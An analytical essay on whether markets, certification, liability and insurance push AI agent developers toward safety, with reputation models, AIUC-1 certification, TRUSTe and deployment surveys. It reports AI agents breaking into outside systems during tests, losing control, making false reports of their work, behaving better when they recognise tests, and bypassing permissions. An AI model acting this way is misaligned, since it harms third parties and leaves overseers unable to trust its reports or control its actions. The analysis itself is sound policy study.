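Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In each case, companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and customers or workers found safety hard to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor think such races end once regulation makes companies bear those consequences.

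Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety and commercial success going together is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to know how much this will hurt the company. They believe that differences in safety helped cause these commercial outcomes.

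Four companies are a small sample, and their results were partly due to regulators rather than the market. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role small but helpful, and also say the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check. They say AI in aviation has had to meet existing safety standards mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short. Most business agents need no licence, so a developer whose agents cause accidents has less to fear than Cruise did.

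Social media companies, by contrast, competed to build more compelling feeds, and TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies arguably gave safety too little weight. They explain the difference from transport partly by how easily people can trace harm to a product. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and if it was, the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about which social harms recommendation systems have caused. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car few people held manufacturers responsible for safety.

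Business agents will probably produce both kinds of harm. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the supplier still owed money will complain, and the firm can find the error in its records. If an agent leaves a security hole in a program, the firm may discover it years later, after several other agents and programmers have changed the code. Even if the firm discovers the harm quickly, it may be unclear who is to blame, as the OpenClaw case showed, because the model and the software around it can come from different companies.

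### What a reputation is worth

Reputation can make a seller keep its promises about quality even without a regulator. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to do this. They assumed that no court enforces the contract and that managers place no value on honesty. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they discover it afterwards and tell everyone else, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of the high-quality product.

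Even with such well-informed buyers, ordinary competition does not keep the seller honest. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing by giving them up. It can gain by selling a poor product once at the price of a good one and then leaving the market. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. The solution is a price premium above the cost of good quality, which the seller keeps earning as long as it stays honest and loses if buyers catch it cheating.

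A simplified version, in which the seller's output stays the same, shows how large the premium must be. Let m be the premium per customer each year, s the yearly saving from cheating and r the interest rate. The premium from staying honest forever is worth m/r today. A seller that cheats earns m + s for one year, which is worth (m + s)/(1 + r) today. Honesty therefore pays when

m/r ≥ (m + s)/(1 + r), or m ≥ rs

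Now suppose that buyers discover the cheating only with probability q each year. The seller can expect to earn (m + s)/(r + q) by cheating, and the condition becomes

m ≥ rs/q

If buyers always find out, but only after n years, the premium must be at least s((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

In the pilot example, a firm that bore the whole loss would pay up to $80,000 a year more for the cautious agent B than for agent A. Suppose caution costs the developer $50,000 a year per customer, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and a dishonest developer could sell A while claiming it was B.

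| When buyers discover the deception | Premium needed per year | Cost of caution plus premium |
|---|---|---|
| Always, within a year | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Always, after five years | $30,500 | $80,500 |
| With a 1% chance each year | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| With a 63% chance each year | $7,900 | $57,900 |

With prompt discovery, both sides gain from an honest sale at a $55,000 premium. A five-year delay in discovery raises the premium needed for an honest sale to just above what the buyer would pay. The 1 per cent row describes a customer that learns about A's risk only by suffering the $20 million loss itself. No realistic premium could keep the developer honest with such a customer. The last row describes 100 such customers who tell one another about their losses. There is about a 63 per cent chance each year that at least one suffers a loss, and the market works almost as well as it does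 with full information.

This is a serious reply to the worry about pilots, because a developer with many customers may fear that one of them will suffer a public disaster. The calculation assumes that losses are independent and that customers can tell carelessness from bad luck. Among 100 users of agent B, there is still a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one loss each year. If customers abandoned a developer after any loss, the premium would have to rise to about $18,100, bringing the total to $68,100, still less than $80,000.

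Klein and Leffler noted that the premium must be higher when buyers communicate poorly, forget past problems or are new to the market and don't know a seller's history. The market for agents has many newcomers, and a firm that loses money through an agent may prefer to keep quiet. Klein and Leffler also assumed that buyers know who made the product. When buyers cannot tell, a bad product damages the whole industry's reputation, so each seller bears only part of the cost of its cheating.

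Some failures come to light only because a developer looks for them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into outside systems during tests. It disclosed four such incidents and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If customers punish every disclosure, a developer that searches its records will do worse than one that does not. Reputation will encourage developers to search only if buyers give some credit for disclosure or suspect developers that never report anything.

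### The race to the top

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks buyers will reward safe AI. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a WIRED article from December 2025. She compared publishing a model's limits and jailbreaks (ways of getting around its safeguards) to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. The footage may shock buyers, but it can reassure them to learn that the company improved the car because of the test.

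Anthropic's broader theory is that rivals will copy whatever safety work wins customers, because customers will come to expect it from every developer. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and describes a market in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's products were already setting something like minimum standards. The strategy tries to use market incentives to improve safety. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Dario Amodei grew concerned while at OpenAI that these incentives, combined with rapid scaling, could undermine safety.

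Anthropic's sales offer some support for this case. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from businesses using its models through its programming interface, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion, according to figures the companies gave investors in 2025. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated from a survey that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, though OpenAI disputes the numbers.

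But Kahn attributes most of this success to Claude being better at tasks businesses cared about, particularly coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for one product because its code was consistently impressive. Claude's higher price in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that buyers pay more for safety. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy, and warned that this might change as models became more alike.

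Anthropic replies that reliability and safety are hard to separate. If the same work makes a model follow instructions and keeps it from doing harm, customers who pay for either performance or safety also pay for the other. This is plausible for preventing false reports and ignored instructions, but less so for preventing severe failures that customers rarely experience, or for making models accept shutdown, which customers rarely test. When Kahn's sources praised Claude's safety, they mostly meant that it resisted misuse and kept company secrets.

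A rival is also more likely to copy what customers can see. Any developer can publish a report on its model's weaknesses, but customers will struggle to tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one. Competition can weaken the leader's own commitments too. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that in 2026 Anthropic revised its pledge and said it would race rivals rather than delay risky AI on its own. The report quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, as saying that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A developer that paused alone would lose customers to those that did not, much as in the race to the bottom that Narayanan and Kapoor found in other industries.

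Advertising safety can also put people off. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how American airlines in the 1930s avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might remind passengers of crashes. Pan Am did advertise its security in the 1980s. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, airlines stopped using the word "safe" in their marketing. Gioino thinks Anthropic's warnings have similarly made the public more suspicious of AI, but she accepts that business buyers see them as a sign of diligence. Since businesses buy most agents for work, her objection has limited force against the idea of a race to the top. Aviation also shows that customers can expect safety without companies openly competing on it, provided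 something else, such as a regulator, maintains the standard.

### A customer that objected to the limits

Some buyers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October.

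The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

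The dispute was about what a customer could do with an agent. The Pentagon's objections show that a powerful buyer may punish a developer for limits that protect other people. They don't show that buyers dislike honesty or corrigibility, since the Pentagon presumably wants agents that report truthfully and stop when its own staff tell them to. This is another case of the externality problem, because the people an autonomous weapon might kill are not the customer. A developer that keeps its limits also has competitors ready to take the work. The AI Futures Project notes that in 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

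Other customers may reward a developer for refusing. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* cites Axios as reporting that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company turned down the Pentagon's demands. A few days of downloads, many of them presumably free, are weak evidence of lasting support. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their original argument, and in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they called the designation a concerning example of government control over AI. They see it as an example of the danger of giving the state too much power over developers, so in their view it does not count against the market.

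### Where the predictions differ

Both sides can accept that developers will neglect any property that buyers never observe. They disagree about failures that barely affect the first year's ROI but that users eventually notice, such as false reports and ignored instructions. If the market works as its defenders say, these failures should become rarer as competition for business customers intensifies, and decline fastest where customers can tell which developer is at fault. If improving performance means sacrificing safety, and developers' other reasons for safety do not grow along with the competition, these failures should become more common.

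If the reputation argument is right, a developer will lose business after a publicised failure, and a well-behaved agent will sell for more than an equally capable agent that behaves badly. Neither should happen if buyers look only at recorded savings. The agents compared must be equally capable, because otherwise buyers could be paying more for better code rather than for safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms will give an agent more freedom only as it proves reliable, and will restrict it closely where mistakes are expensive. Catalini and colleagues, by contrast, predict that firms will hand agents more and more work that is too expensive to check.

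## The case for measuring, certifying and insuring safety

Some people who accept that firms neglect safety think this can be fixed, because safety can be made easier to measure. Car buyers cannot see how a car will behave in a crash, but they can look up its crash-test rating and may pay less to insure a safer model. Similar tools could work for AI agents. Testers could publish how often each agent misreports its work, auditors could certify agents that meet a standard, and insurers could charge less to cover certified agents. Courts could make firms pay for the harm their agents cause, and large buyers could refuse agents that lack a certificate.

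### Why one tool may not be enough

In the earlier example, agent A saves $1.0 million a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $20 million loss, and agent B saves $0.9 million with a 0.1 per cent risk. Suppose the firm bears only $5 million of that loss and its customers bear the other $15 million. A is then worth $0.95 million a year to the firm and B $0.895 million. A firm that knows both risks exactly still picks A, although B is better by $80,000 a year when customers' losses are included.

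Liability has the opposite weakness. A court might make the firm pay the whole $20 million, but a firm that judges by a pilot in which no loss occurred will still compare $1.0 million with $0.9 million and pick A.

| | Firm bears $5m of the loss | Firm bears all $20m |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm knows only the pilot results** | A ($1.00m against $0.90m) | A ($1.00m against $0.90m) |
| **Firm knows the true risks** | A ($0.95m against $0.895m) | B ($0.80m against $0.88m) |

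Measurement lets the firm learn which agent is safer, and liability makes it bear losses that would otherwise fall on others. This firm needs both before it will switch from A to B. Liability also creates demand for measurement. A firm that would bear the whole loss gains $80,000 a year by switching to B, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for a test that distinguishes the agents. A firm that would bear only $5 million should pay nothing for the test, since it would choose A whatever the result.

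### Testing agents before they cause losses

A firm that waits for real losses needs hundreds of agent-years to learn much about rare ones. Testers can learn faster by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten chance each year of meeting a situation in which acting without approval would cost $20 million. If A acts without approval in 10 per cent of such situations and B in 1 per cent, their yearly risks of that loss are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, as in the example. Testers who staged 100 of these situations for each agent would expect A to fail about ten times and B about once, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

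Honesty and corrigibility can be tested the same way. A tester can give an agent a file that won't open and see whether it admits it couldn't read it, or order the agent to stop halfway through a task it has strong instructions to finish and see whether it complies. Some comparisons are already public. For example, the security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 that shows how often different developers' agents cheat.

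The value of these results depends on which situations testers stage. Testers can measure how often an agent fails in a dangerous situation, but they may not know how often a particular firm's work will produce one, and they may fail to imagine some dangers. An agent that recognises a test may also behave better than it would at work. Once buyers reward a test score, developers have a reason to train for it. Wang and Huang's theorem implies that this would draw effort away from the safety properties the test omits. Testers can limit the problem by changing the situations often and keeping some of them secret, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

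### Certificates for agents

Few buyers will study test results themselves. A certificate reduces those results to a yes or no that a purchasing department can write into a contract. Two AI standards already offer certification, and they cover different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited bodies certify organisations that meet it. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard applies to the management system, not to how an agent behaves. A company could therefore be certified without anyone having tested whether its agents report their work truthfully.

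AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is specifically for agents. It has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The controls address risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter, and outside auditors collect evidence once a year. One auditor, BSI, says in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses the applicant's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

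AIUC expects the certificate to pay for itself through insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that certified agents could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Kvist thinks that government regulation is hard to get right and that developers are already backing away from their voluntary commitments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, considers AIUC-1 most relevant to regulated industries such as health care and finance, where AI decisions carry legal liability. That fits the example, in which a firm has a reason to care about the test only if it faces most of the loss.

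The standard does not define "AI agent", so the company applying for a certificate decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. It also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent and model versions the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This matters a lot when developers replace their models every few months.

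AIUC-1 is weakest on some of the properties that are hardest to measure. Safety has twelve requirements, more than any other area, but the security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls it "incredibly opaque and subjective". Zeltser warns that in safety and society, where auditors must rely on judgement, a company can sometimes satisfy a requirement with documents alone. A buyer could then pay for evidence that a company has a policy on harmful behaviour but learn little about how often its agent behaves harmfully.

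Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. That incentive does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, but it works better for common failures than for rare ones, because an insurer can collect premiums on an agent like A for years before the first large claim.

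Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AIUC had joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, a widely used security report on service companies. The two organizations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's involvement may give buyers more confidence in the auditors, but AIUC still earns money from companies that pass.

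### How earlier certificates fared

The record of website seals is discouraging. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined about half a million popular websites, some with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy practices. He assessed the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software filled in sign-up forms and installed downloads, then recorded the junk mail and spyware that followed. By this measure, 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without its seal.

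Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the worst sellers are the keenest to take part. As Edelman shows, a certificate is a good sign only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy sellers are. His counts imply that untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the TRUSTe seal, at 38 in every 10,000, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites. TRUSTe's certified sites still did worse after he allowed for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

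The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the few dozen sites that held it in 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4 per cent of all members, including less popular ones, were. Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit while users were slow to notice the change.

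TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It also relied mostly on the sites' own accounts of their practices. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that about 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still attract worse applicants than average. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, also judged sites partly on junk mail and bundled advertising software, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. But users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and buyers of agents could easily read too much into a certificate as well.

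The BBBOnLine seal programme did better. It examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. That sample is too small to show that its sites were more trustworthy than average. The checks were slow, applicants had to queue, and the programme later closed to new members.

Governments ran into both problems when they tried to certify secure software, whose buyers mostly could not tell good security from bad. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe the Orange Book, an American scheme in which civil servants at the National Security Agency evaluated products at public expense. The evaluators were cautious and took so long that approved products were often too outdated to use. Managers who wanted newer software began to accept products whose makers had only started the evaluation process, and many of those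 makers never finished it.

NATO governments replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria, under which vendors pay commercial laboratories to do most evaluations. Vendors therefore looked for the most lenient laboratory. National agencies could revoke a laboratory's licence but rarely wanted to, even after a scandal, because doing so might damage confidence in the whole scheme.

Certifiers of agents face the same choice, but it is harder because models change faster than operating systems did. A thorough certifier may finish after the developer has replaced the model, while a quick one paid by the developer may pass almost any agent. AIUC's quarterly tests are a sensible response to the pace of change. Edelman suggested discouraging lax certification by making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, and by publishing the complaints they receive. A certifier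 that insures the agents it passes already has some of this liability, provided it can pay the claims.

### Making firms pay

Banks offer an old example of how liability changes behaviour. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card payment unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid giving refunds by telling customers that they were mistaken or lying. Anderson and Moore report that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless. The two countries' banks differ in many ways, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that a firm can avoid liability and still end up worse off.

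Liability gives a firm too little reason to be careful when the firm cannot pay for the harm it might do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms in this position, who can lose only what they have, however large the damages. In the example, a firm with $5 million that is legally liable for the whole $20 million loss still picks A, because it can lose no more than a firm that is liable for only $5 million. It would need about $11.1 million to lose before it preferred B. Many startups that sell or use agents have less than that, and no firm could pay for a large enough disaster.

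One solution is to require firms to insure for the full amount. A firm with $5 million would not do so willingly, because full cover for A would cost about $200,000 a year, while going without costs it an expected $50,000. But according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve firms' incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful each firm is, and to weaken those incentives when insurers cannot.

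The next table applies this to agents A and B. The firm is liable for the whole loss, and an insurer that breaks even charges $200,000 a year to cover A and $20,000 to cover B. An insurer that cannot tell the agents apart has to charge $200,000 for either, because firms will choose A at any flat price. The figures in brackets are the yearly values of A and B to the firm.

| Firm's assets | No insurance | Insurer can tell A from B | Insurer cannot tell |
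|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | A ($0.95m, $0.895m) | B ($0.80m, $0.88m) | A ($0.80m, $0.70m) |
| $15m | B ($0.85m, $0.885m) | B ($0.80m, $0.88m) | A ($0.80m, $0.70m) |

If the insurer can distinguish the two agents, compulsory cover leads the poorer firm to choose B. If it cannot, the richer firm switches from B to A, because it no longer has its own money at stake and gets no discount for caution. The insurer does not need a precise estimate of the risk, because any discount for B of more than $100,000 a year is enough. Shavell also notes a drawback that the table omits, which is that compulsory insurance may keep some small firms out of an activity when it would be better for them to take part.

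### Whether insurers can tell

An insurer sees many more agents than any single deployer. If it covers 1,000 firms that use A and 1,000 that use B, it should expect about ten losses a year from the first group and one from the second, so it would soon learn which agent is riskier. The $200 million in premiums from A's users would roughly cover their claims in an ordinary year.

This holds only if the losses are independent. If all 1,000 firms run the same model and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the expected cost is unchanged, but the insurer faces a bill of $20 billion about once a century and no claims in the other years. It would learn nothing from the years without claims and, being judgment proof itself, could not pay when the disaster came.

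Anderson and Moore described the same difficulty in insurance against computer attacks, which often exploit a flaw in a program that many firms use. In principle, such insurance should improve security, because underwriters send experts to inspect a client's systems and learn over time to price the risks. But when Anderson and Moore surveyed the research in the 2000s, the market was underdeveloped and little used. They cited work showing that correlated risks lead firms to spend too little on both security and insurance. They also doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made software vendors responsible for these losses. A leading AI developer might have the same trouble, since so many firms depend on each of its models.

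Insurers have nevertheless begun to cover agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1 certification, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the agents do when ElevenLabs' customers use them, and the certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other attempts to make a system misbehave. Voice agents are a good place to start because a wrong answer to a caller usually does limited damage. For the same reason, the policy is weak evidence that anyone can insure an agent that controls payments or software at thousands of firms.

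Cyber insurers were also adapting their policies to rogue agents by August 2026, and a training body opened enrolment for a credential in AI insurance the following month (Insurance Journal, *Risk & Insurance Education Alliance Opens Enrollment for Certified AI Insurance Credential*, 2026). Catalini and colleagues expect insurance to lead firms to check more of their agents' work. It will do that only if insurers make checking a condition of cover or charge less to firms that do it. An insurer that excludes harm by agents leaves the deployer to bear the loss, which encourages caution mainly in rich firms.

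### California's suit against OpenAI

A current lawsuit may help to settle how much developers have to pay for unsafe AI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the Attorney General's office argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is an externality argument, and it implies that the developer should pay that cost.

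OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If other developers do have the same problem, that weakens the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but not the economic case for liability, which would apply to all of them.

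Barmann also reports that California wants damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and court orders instead. Civil penalties normally go to the state rather than the victims, which matters greatly to the victims but makes little difference to deterrence. In the example, a firm that would bear $5 million of the loss and pay a $15 million penalty has the same reason to choose B as a firm that must compensate everyone. Florida, which sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, did ask for damages. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm even if it was not careless (PPC Land, 2026).

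The agents in the California case were still in testing, so no buyer had chosen them and no deployer's certificate or insurance policy would have prevented the attack. Protecting people from agents in development requires pressure on the developer, because better purchasing can protect them only from agents on sale.

The case also shows how much liability depends on information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give the state details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If courts punished only the incidents that became public, they would discourage companies from disclosing them, as customers can. Requiring companies to report incidents, and penalizing them for hiding any, would reduce this problem.

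### Rules for buyers

One careful buyer has little influence on developers, but a rule that applies to thousands of buyers can change which agents are profitable to build. Governments can impose such a rule by law or adopt one for their own purchases.

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on deployers of AI for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

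Firms still choose which agent to buy under these rules, but a firm that must pay for oversight anyway will catch more false reports, so a dishonest agent will look less cheap. However, the high-risk list leaves out a lot, usually including agents that process invoices or write software, which could still cause very large losses.

### Problems that stay hidden

Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems leads to an objection to this whole approach. Dai assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system with an unsolved safety problem they can see, but may well release one with problems they cannot see or understand. Solving a legible problem would then bring the release forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. Dai, who is mainly concerned with threats to humanity's survival and long-term future, concludes that work on highly legible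 problems has low or even negative value.

Solving a visible safety problem faster can lead a developer to release a more dangerous system. Suppose a system also has a hidden problem that researchers will need four years to solve. If others solve the visible problem in two years, the developer releases the system with the hidden one unsolved. If they take six years, the hidden problem is solved before release.

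Dai does not oppose measurement, and argues that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. In Dai's view, solving the visible problem is dangerous when others remain hidden. A certificate tends to draw attention to the problems that auditors can test while also indicating to buyers that a particular agent has dealt with them. Kvist told Fortune that certification gives firms a reason to adopt agents sooner, which is a selling point for AIUC but also the effect that worries Dai.

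One reply, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that some hidden problems may be impossible to solve without first solving more visible ones. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much more capable systems. By the same reasoning, testers who learn to catch an agent lying about a spreadsheet may be better prepared to catch subtler lies. Dai would question how strong this dependence is, and ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

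Other readers distrusted any argument against making a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly, since one could say that about almost any improvement. Dai answered that many people in AI safety already accept a similar argument against making AI more capable, even though the harm there also depends partly on what others do with the results. A critic thought the cases differed because work on capabilities directly builds the dangerous thing.

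For business agents, Dai's argument is weakest in assuming that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved before deploying. Firms kept using coding agents after OpenAI admitted that Codex had made false claims. If a visible problem does not delay deployment, solving it reduces harm without speeding up deployment much. The argument is stronger where a visible problem does hold a firm back, as when a bank will not use an agent until somebody insures it.

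The argument also matters more when a mistake is permanent. A firm that adopts a certified invoice agent too early can discover a hidden fault, turn the agent off and tell the certifier to add a test. Early use can even reveal hidden problems sooner. The problems that concern Dai may not allow a second attempt. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists manipulation of people by AI, whether intended or not. It also lists the possibility that AI will give some people so much power that it corrupts their values, and it is hard to see how an auditor would test for that.

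Dai doubts that anyone can make all these problems clear to the people who need to understand them. Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, which makes it very risky to base major decisions only on the visible ones. A certificate could help if it listed what the auditors had not tested as prominently as what they had. Companies that pay for certificates have little reason to ask for such a list, so insurers, regulators or large buyers would probably have to ask for it.

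## What surveys of agent deployments show

If buyers neglect what they cannot measure, this should show in how firms choose and supervise agents. The evidence so far is mixed. Firms adopt agents mainly to save time, and few demand independent evidence that an agent is safe. But they also restrict their agents heavily and accept delays to keep them under control. The surveys give very little sign that firms choose a model because it is more honest or easier to stop.

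The most detailed evidence is in *Measuring Agents in Production*, by researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and three other institutions. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses about agents in pilots or in production (regular use on real work). Every question was optional, so some results depend on very few answers.

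| Question | Result | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you build the agent? (several answers allowed) | Productivity 80%; fewer hours of human work 72%; risk mitigation 12% | 66 |
| Which kind of challenge is the greatest? | Core technical performance 38%; compliance and user trust 17%; transparency and governance 3% | 29 |
| How many steps does it take before a person intervenes? | At most 10 steps 68%; fewer than five 47% | 60 |
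| How do you evaluate its work? (several answers allowed) | People 74%; another AI model 52%; fixed rules 42% | 31 |
| Do you test it on a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers? | No 75% | 20 (interviews) |

### Why teams build agents and how they choose models

The gap between 80 per cent for productivity and 12 per cent for risk mitigation looks like strong evidence that firms leave out what they cannot measure, and the researchers partly explain it that way. Teams can show a productivity gain by timing the agent against the old process, but showing a reduction in risk takes much longer.

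The survey question was about reasons for building an agent. The 12 per cent are eight teams that wanted an agent to reduce some risk. The other 58 may still have cared a lot about the risks that the agent itself created.

The 3 per cent for governance is even weaker evidence, since it is one person out of 29. Even with a random sample, the true share could be from below 1 to about 17 per cent. Respondents were also ranking difficulties, not what they valued. A team might rank governance low because it had solved the problem, because its agent did nothing important, or because nobody had thought about it.

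The categories also match the safety properties poorly. "Core technical performance" includes reliability, which the researchers define as the probability of working without failure for a given period. An agent that invents data is unreliable in this sense, so some of the 38 per cent may have been thinking of honesty. None of the five categories specifically covers whether an agent admits its failures or stops when told to.

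According to the interviews, engineers usually tried the most capable models available to them and picked the one that did best on their task. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from commercial developers, and teams reported that running costs were negligible next to the pay of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved. This is evidence against the crudest version of the worry about ROI, in which firms buy the cheapest agent. These teams were willing to pay for quality, but they could judge it only by their tests, so any false reports that the tests missed would have counted in a model's favour.

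Returns can be hard to measure too. Only 39 per cent of respondents had compared their agent with a person or existing software, and 26 per cent said no meaningful comparison existed, so the ROI figures for some of these agents must be little better than guesses.

The sample is clearly biased because the researchers looked for successful deployments and found participants through their own contacts and events for people who build agents. Firms that abandoned an agent after a bad accident would mostly be missing. The respondents were also mainly engineers, who may worry about different things from the managers who approve the spending.

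### Control through restrictions

Sixteen of the 20 teams made their agents follow a fixed sequence of tasks. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but cannot depart from the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

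Teams also limited what their agents could do. Six gave them read-only access, so an agent investigating a fault could write a report and propose a repair, but an engineer had to carry it out. Three used sandboxes, and one let its agent act on the live system only through a restricted set of commands. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

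Teams accepted these limits even though they reduced speed and scope. Deployed agents also took fewer steps without human involvement than prototypes and research systems did, which suggests that teams tighten control before they put an agent to work. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that firms will restrict agents wherever mistakes are expensive, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers ignore every risk that does not appear in the first year's figures.

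However, a firm that relies on restrictions has less reason to pay extra for a cautious model, so its precautions don't give developers more incentive to make models safer. Restrictions work well against unauthorised actions but don't prevent false reports, because a read-only agent can still invent the contents of a document it failed to open. They also leave corrigibility mostly untested. If an agent hands back control after five steps, its owner has few chances to learn whether it would stop when told to in the middle of a long task. If the firm later allows 500 steps, the agent's good record will be weak evidence of how it responds to being interrupted.

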